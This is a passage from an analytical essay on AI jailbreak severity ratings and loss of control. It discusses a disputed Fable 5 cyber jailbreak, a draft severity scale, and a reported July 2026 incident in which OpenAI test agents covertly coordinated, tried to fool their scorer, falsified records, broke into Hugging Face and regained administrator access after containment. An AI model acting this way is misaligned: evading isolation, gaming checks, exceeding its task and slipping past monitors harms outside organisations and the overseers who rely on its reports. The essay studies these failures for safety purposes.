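People who knew about the case disagreed on what to call it. Anthropic first described it as a "narrow" potential jailbreak and later as a "minor" one, which is less serious than "narrow" in its terminology. Sacks considered it grave. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that it was not a jailbreak, because the system was working as intended. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described its severity as contested.

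Part of the confusion comes from the safety margin, the harmless work that safeguards block only as a precaution. If a jailbreak means getting a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, it is unclear whether the term covers this work. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets a little way past the classifiers will probably reach only harmless work. But outsiders see the model refuse and then comply, which looks the same whether or not the work was harmless. A developer that widens its margin may therefore face more reports of jailbreaks even as its model becomes safer.

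CNAS also mentions reports of further jailbreaks from researchers at several other companies. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), states flatly that people got around the restriction on cyberattacks, and his readers connect this with a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. None of these claims came with public evidence that anyone had reached Mythos-level abilities. CyberScoop found no outside research that demonstrated this, and at the end of June Anthropic said that every jailbreak reported so far was minor.

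### The repair and its price

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, but the first talks ended without agreement. The press reported at the time that officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

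Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

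The 99% figure applies to one known technique. The Go program KataGo also learned to resist known attacks, yet new variations on them still beat it. People who keep trying might also get through, so the classifier still relies on monitoring to stop them.

When the new classifier blocks a request, it goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. An attacker therefore loses very little unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The new classifier is better evidence that Anthropic can close a reported hole within three weeks than that this hole was worth closing.

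Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that attackers can use foreign and open-weight models with fewer restrictions. She thinks the danger lies in software flaws, which remain whether or not a model is allowed to point them out.

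Her argument is strong for flaws that many models can find, but weaker for those that only Mythos can find. In that case, blocking the model denies attackers help they couldn't get from other models, and gives defenders with access to Mythos time to fix the flaws.

Anthropic made other changes that may matter more than the classifier. It set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, and a programme for researchers to submit them. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

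The response was quick by the time condition for monitoring. Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after the letter and had a repair in service within three weeks, while the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case allows itself a month. But Anthropic could do this only because the models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. It also learned of the jailbreak from a friendly investor, whereas a criminal who had found it would have had good reason to keep it secret.

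### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

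Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
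| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the developer will need a long time to repair the safeguard. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

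Capability gain matters most because a score of zero on that axis ends the assessment. The jailbreak in the Log4Shell example therefore falls from a serious rating in 2021 to CJS-0 today, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

Testers can settle most of the dispute over Fable 5 by rating the jailbreak on this scale. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak added no capability and rates CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If the same technique could also have unlocked abilities unique to Mythos, it would rate much higher. To find out, testers can run the report's tasks on other models and try the technique on harder tasks. CNAS recommends that the government set up a permanent process for this kind of testing.

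The scale Anthropic drafted after the dispute conveniently supports the position it took during the dispute. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that companies maintaining the scale used to rate their own models will face the same doubts as software vendors that rate flaws in their own products.

The newsletter's other criticism is that the CJS scale could mislead people much as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has. Security teams have used CVSS for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations repaired flaws in order of their scores, though the scores do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected computer is. Similarly, none of the CJS scale's four axes covers what the model can access, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than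 in one that answers customers' questions.

CNAS proposes a rival set of axes that would capture some of this. Three of them resemble Anthropic's, but the fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic calls its own scale an early draft and does not seem to have published a later version as of early October 2026.

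### Rating a jailbreak of the first superintelligence

Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks that use current models, so applying it to a superintelligence is an extrapolation. But it helps show which parts of Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would still work for one.

The argument that other models can do the same would fail for the first superintelligence. No other model could match its distinctive abilities, so a jailbreak that released them would get the highest score for capability gain. Its total score could still be moderate if the technique was narrow, laborious and secret. Subtracting points for these traits makes sense for ordinary cyberattacks, because they keep the number of attacks small. That is much less reassuring if a single attack could be catastrophic, and the assessors would then have to use their discretion to raise the level.

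The highest level, CJS-4, would cover disasters of very different sizes. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that people are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a jailbreak that could end civilisation would get the same rating. No axis measures whether the damage is reversible, which the single-failure argument depends on. The closest criterion is the rule about safeguards that take a long time to repair, but repairing a safeguard does not undo the damage an attacker has already done.

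Once several companies had equally capable systems, the argument would apply again, and a jailbreak of any one of them might rate close to zero. Log4Shell's rating fell to zero partly because defenders can now detect it. The rating for a superintelligence's dangerous abilities could instead fall to zero because anyone could get them from a rival company's system. That rating would be correct in the sense that repairing the first company's safeguards would achieve little, but people would be in more danger than when the rating was high.

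The same thing could happen gradually. If each new model made an attacker 30% more effective than the last, ten models would make the attacker almost 14 times as effective, but each jailbreak would look like a small gain over what was already available. Although comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to decide whether to recall it, it is a poor way to judge whether the whole industry has become too dangerous.

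Jailbreaks would therefore have the highest ratings after the first superintelligence arrives and before others match it. That period might be short. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. A developer could use the time to let defenders repair what they can before everyone has the same abilities, as Anthropic did with its restricted release of Mythos.

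If a jailbreak happened during that period, switching the system off within five hours would stop further requests, but it would not take back what the attacker had already obtained or stop copies already running elsewhere. This hardly mattered with Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers had obtained only what they could have got from a weaker model. The case is good evidence that people can survive and repair a jailbreak of that kind, but q remains unknown for a system that can do decisive harm in its first unblocked session.

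## Loss of control without a jailbreaker

A jailbreak could start a loss of control by giving a system a harmful goal, as in Witt's imagined prompt about never being turned off. A misaligned system already has such a goal from its training, so it needs no attacker. Once either system acts on its goal, the people trying to stop it face much the same problem.

A misaligned system might also jailbreak another one, which would combine the two dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects misuse and misaligned action to become harder to tell apart as AI systems act more independently. The Indian Express quotes his prediction that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get their cooperation.

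### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release.

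METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

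The trouble began with tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could have submitted their answers without hiding how they got them.

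| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
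| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and starts to contain them |

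OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents, almost eight weeks after the first signs in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the message board.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

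OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Many agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not discover, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

The clean-up was also harder than switching off a program. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began to rebuild the affected systems. But the day before, agents running a different internal model had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the research model and closely related models, but six days later they found another version still running.

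Most public information about the damage and the response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company under an agreement that limited them to seven questions and to dates OpenAI chose. They could not assess how well the safeguards had worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also breached three outside organisations during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents hacked a German-language wiki as well.

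### Human and AI adversaries

The breach gives some evidence about how a misaligned system differs from a human jailbreaker. In the table, "fleet" means all the copies of a model that its developer is running.

| | A human jailbreaker | A misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Usually has to infer them from refusals | May work inside the developer's systems and be able to inspect them |
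| Patience | Gives up if the work takes too long | Continues until its time or computing budget runs out |
| Number of copies | Normally controls only a few sessions | May have thousands of copies with the same tendency |
| The rest of the fleet | Usually still aligned and able to help defenders | Suspect, because it had the same training |

The agents knew the safeguards better than an outsider would, but far from perfectly. They discovered software flaws that OpenAI did not know about, but they also read the published paper on ExploitGym and drew the wrong conclusion about the scorer. Some agents ran experiments that would give the others information but were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, a sacrifice that a human attacker's colleagues are rarely willing to make.

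OpenAI was partly responsible for the agents' persistence, because it wants models that keep working on hard problems. It found that the longer agents were allowed to reason, the more likely they were to use the message board. This persistence undermines the kind of safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, which relies on people giving up, because a system that never tires continues until a person or a limit on its budget stops it.

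Having many copies helps most when they share what they learn. If an attack has five steps, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of working out any given step, a lone agent has about a three-in-a-trillion chance of working out all five. If 700 agents pool their discoveries, there is a 97% chance that at least one works out a given step, and an 86% chance that the group works out all five. The real advantage is smaller, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. Still, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The group did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period they studied.

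The last row of the table matters most for a superintelligence, because defenders would need help from the other copies. In July, 533 agents were already active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. Many joined because they thought it would help the group.

A few agents behaved better. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to deceive people at Hugging Face. So copies that share a tendency do not always act alike, but a developer would be unwise to rely on a small minority dissenting.

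The investigators ran into a milder version of the same problem. They had far too many transcripts to read, so they used AI to analyse them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. One reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed to a footnote about an agent that had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The first AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive, and a second, asked to check, suggested that the first had made it sound too alarming. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying. But if AI systems are lenient towards copies of themselves even when they mean no harm, a fleet that did mean harm could make such an investigation worthless.

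### Which replies still hold

Some replies to the single-failure argument assume that the attacker is a person outside the company. Banning accounts and checking passports are useless against a system that has no account. A stronger remedy is for the developer to shut down every copy running on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. That works only if the developer knows that something is wrong and can find every copy, and OpenAI had trouble with both.

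Loss of control without a jailbreaker most weakens Barak's reply that aligned systems will outnumber and outmatch hostile ones. The reply could still hold if the defenders use a model from another company, with different training. But that model would have to be nearly as capable as the system it was watching, and there may be no such model when the first superintelligence is built.

Physical obstacles hold up much better, because a misaligned system needs laboratory equipment, materials and physical labor just as much as a jailbreaker does. The July attack took place entirely on computers, so it provides no evidence about how a system would get past such obstacles.

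Layered safeguards can still work if the layers are independent. OpenAI's main security lesson from the breach is that no single control should be considered reliable, and that each goal needs several separate controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. This is also standard advice for defending against human attackers, but it matters more when hundreds of agents can probe every control at once and share any misconfiguration they find.

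The record on monitoring is mixed. Barak argued that an attacker has to escape notice at every step, and the agents did not manage this. People or programs at OpenAI noticed something in May, in June and again at the start of July, but the response was too weak. OpenAI also failed badly on the time condition for monitoring, taking nine days to identify an attack that lasted about three. Hugging Face, the victim, did better, which is partly why the damage stayed limited.

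Monitoring a group is also harder than monitoring one system. If a thousand agents each do a small part of an attack, a reviewer may find nothing alarming in any one transcript. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion expects this to become a bigger problem than hidden reasoning, because the employee who handles alerts will see only summaries written by other AI systems.

The breach supports the reply about testing more than it supports the other replies. The main worry about testing a misaligned system is that it will behave well until the test is over. These agents behaved badly during a test, and often described their intentions openly in their reasoning. This supports Christiano's earlier view that developers can learn about misalignment from weaker systems, but it does not show that a system able to plan further ahead would be as open.

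### How near it came to a takeover

Christiano returned to the subject in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He defines an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years.

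The podcast 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, summarises in its introduction his view that the July breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. In this account, the agents began with a task they could not complete, looked for ways to cheat, worked together, and ended up in control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. The breach differed from an attempted takeover mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

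Both were largely missing. Greenblatt (2026) writes in the summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but these were small and obvious tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. The agents' ambition was also limited. Their activity on Hugging Face fell sharply once they had learned little about the scorer there and many of the runs had ended. A system that wanted power for its own sake would have had strong reason to continue.

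Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless thinks the remaining distance to a takeover may be short. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the breach with the cheating that people knew of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She writes that, measured from that cheating, the breach "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. She is judging how far the behaviour has changed, not the probability of a takeover.

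In her scenario, the loss of control starts inside the AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, which she expects them to be able to do within about six months. They would then weaken the monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group would gradually gain control of the company and of the next generation of systems. By then, governments and armies might also depend on those systems.

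Every stage after the first needs further evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist for any route to disaster. But the first stage is less far-fetched than it was before July. The agents had already gained administrator access at OpenAI more than once and had learned to falsify records that a human investigator might read. To reach that stage, they would mainly have needed a reason to hide from people as well as from a scorer.

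The breach itself did little damage. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes Christiano describing this and similar incidents as "very small-scale harms". He worries that the same behaviour in a far more capable system could cause irreversible harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises a version of the claim in which the agents run on an imagined GPT-10, and the company might be unable to afford to undo the damage or might not survive the attempt.

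Mowshowitz agrees with Christiano, but suspects that many people do not believe this step, and calls it a key crux. He lists several ways such an incident could end well: the system might stop once it has its high score, it might judge a takeover too risky, or people might notice in time to put things right.

How long people have to prepare depends on how fast AI improves. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says he thinks AI made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. But mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, and Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for its experiments.

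He gives several probabilities, including a roughly 50% chance of a takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. But he says there is no model or record of comparable events from which to calculate them, so they mainly reflect how worried he is.

### The sceptical reading

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) takes the opposite view of the same facts. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI and have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, and turned off the standard safeguards that protect its commercial products. In their view, the agents repeated tactics that had worked before, many of which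 human hackers have used for decades.

Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the incident, did not see malice either. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do.

OpenAI's findings support much of the sceptics' explanation. The company reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the breach, and that it had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of bounds. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

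But Christiano explains the cause in nearly the same way. He argues that training produces systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. The two sides differ over whether developers can train the cheating out. The sceptics regard it as a useful discovery about a prototype. Christiano replies that when developers punish cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

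The single-failure argument depends less on volition than on how much harm a system can do and whether anyone can stop it. A lorry with failed brakes has no intentions, but it can still kill people. The sceptics partly agree, since they write that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. Volition matters more for predicting what a system will do. A system that has only learned shortcuts for passing tests has no obvious reason to plan against humanity over several years.

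Their strongest point is that the safeguards were missing. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models that have reasonable safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second AI system that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

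That is a large improvement, but a company that ran 100 times as many agents could expect about as many attacks as before. It also offers less protection when a superintelligence would first be dangerous. Developers build and test their most capable models internally before releasing them, and they often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. A safeguard that exists only in the finished product would not prevent a failure before release.

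The sceptics compare these tests to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits to find out how it fails. The comparison is good, but people plan test flights so that a crash will hurt as few bystanders as possible. In July, OpenAI's test damaged another company before anyone at OpenAI knew the test had gone wrong.

Pachocki's view is harder to place in either camp. In a September essay, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants outside bodies to enforce minimum safety standards and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist, but he did not call for the whole industry to slow down. As an OpenAI executive, he has good information and a commercial reason to sound more confident than he does. But sceptics sometimes suspect AI companies of wanting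 a slowdown to save money, so his warning is not conclusive.

He is especially concerned about the written reasoning that made the July investigation possible. He reports that newer models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that some of the latest do not write it out at all. Investigators of a similar breach next year might know what the agents did but not why.

### Vulnerability without catastrophe

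The breach was probably a "deviation", the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. That grade extends up to the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. The breach was more persistent than its cost suggests, since agents regained access after OpenAI had shut down the service they first took over.

Stix and colleagues focus on what they call a "state of vulnerability" more than on single incidents. Society enters this state when AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. They expect society to reach this state eventually, because each extra permission makes a system more useful, unless people manage the resulting pressure to use AI in more important roles.

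Vulnerability does not have to lead to catastrophe. Stix and colleagues think people could hold this vulnerable state in "perennial suspension" with emergency plans, strict monitoring and limits on what each system may do. Similarly, a person with a severe nut allergy may live to old age, still allergic, by reading labels and carrying medicine.

This is a real alternative to the claim that one failure must be fatal. It is also demanding, because Stix and colleagues consider it very likely that society will at some point face a threat of losing control. Suppose such a threat arises once every two years on average, and people stop 99% of them. The yearly risk of losing control is then about 0.5%, which adds up to a 22% chance of at least one loss of control in 50 years. Suspension can last only if the precautions keep improving, or if people reduce the number of systems that could cause a disaster.

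Their practical advice is that developers should give a system only the tools and permissions it needs for its job. This limits what an outside jailbreaker could do with the system, and equally what a misaligned system could do on its own. It would also have been good advice for an evaluation in which an agent needed only one target to attack.

### What survived incidents can show

The incidents of 2026 are useful evidence about how failures begin. They show that agents may cooperate without being asked, that cheating in training can turn into an attack on outsiders, and that a large company can overlook warnings for weeks. Researchers had predicted some of this behaviour, but they could not have learned from those predictions how long on-call staff would take to react.

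These incidents are much weaker evidence about whether people would recover from a worse failure. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so every incident in the record is one that people survived, whether such failures are almost always harmless or very often fatal. This is the difficulty behind Yudkowsky's "first critical try".

The same reasoning does not apply to smaller disasters. If an AI system escaped and killed 10,000 people, there would be many witnesses. The absence of such an event is evidence that the systems of 2026, as people have used them so far, do not often cause mass deaths by themselves.

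The record may also make AI systems look less careful than they are. Suppose half of all incidents involve clumsy agents, which developers catch 90% of the time, and half involve careful ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Clumsy agents would then account for 90% of the known incidents. The agents in July exchanged tens of thousands of messages and caused an outage, and OpenAI still took weeks to understand what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications in the transcripts they examined. A hidden operation of the kind Cotra describes would be missing from the record for as long as it succeeded, even though everyone was still alive.
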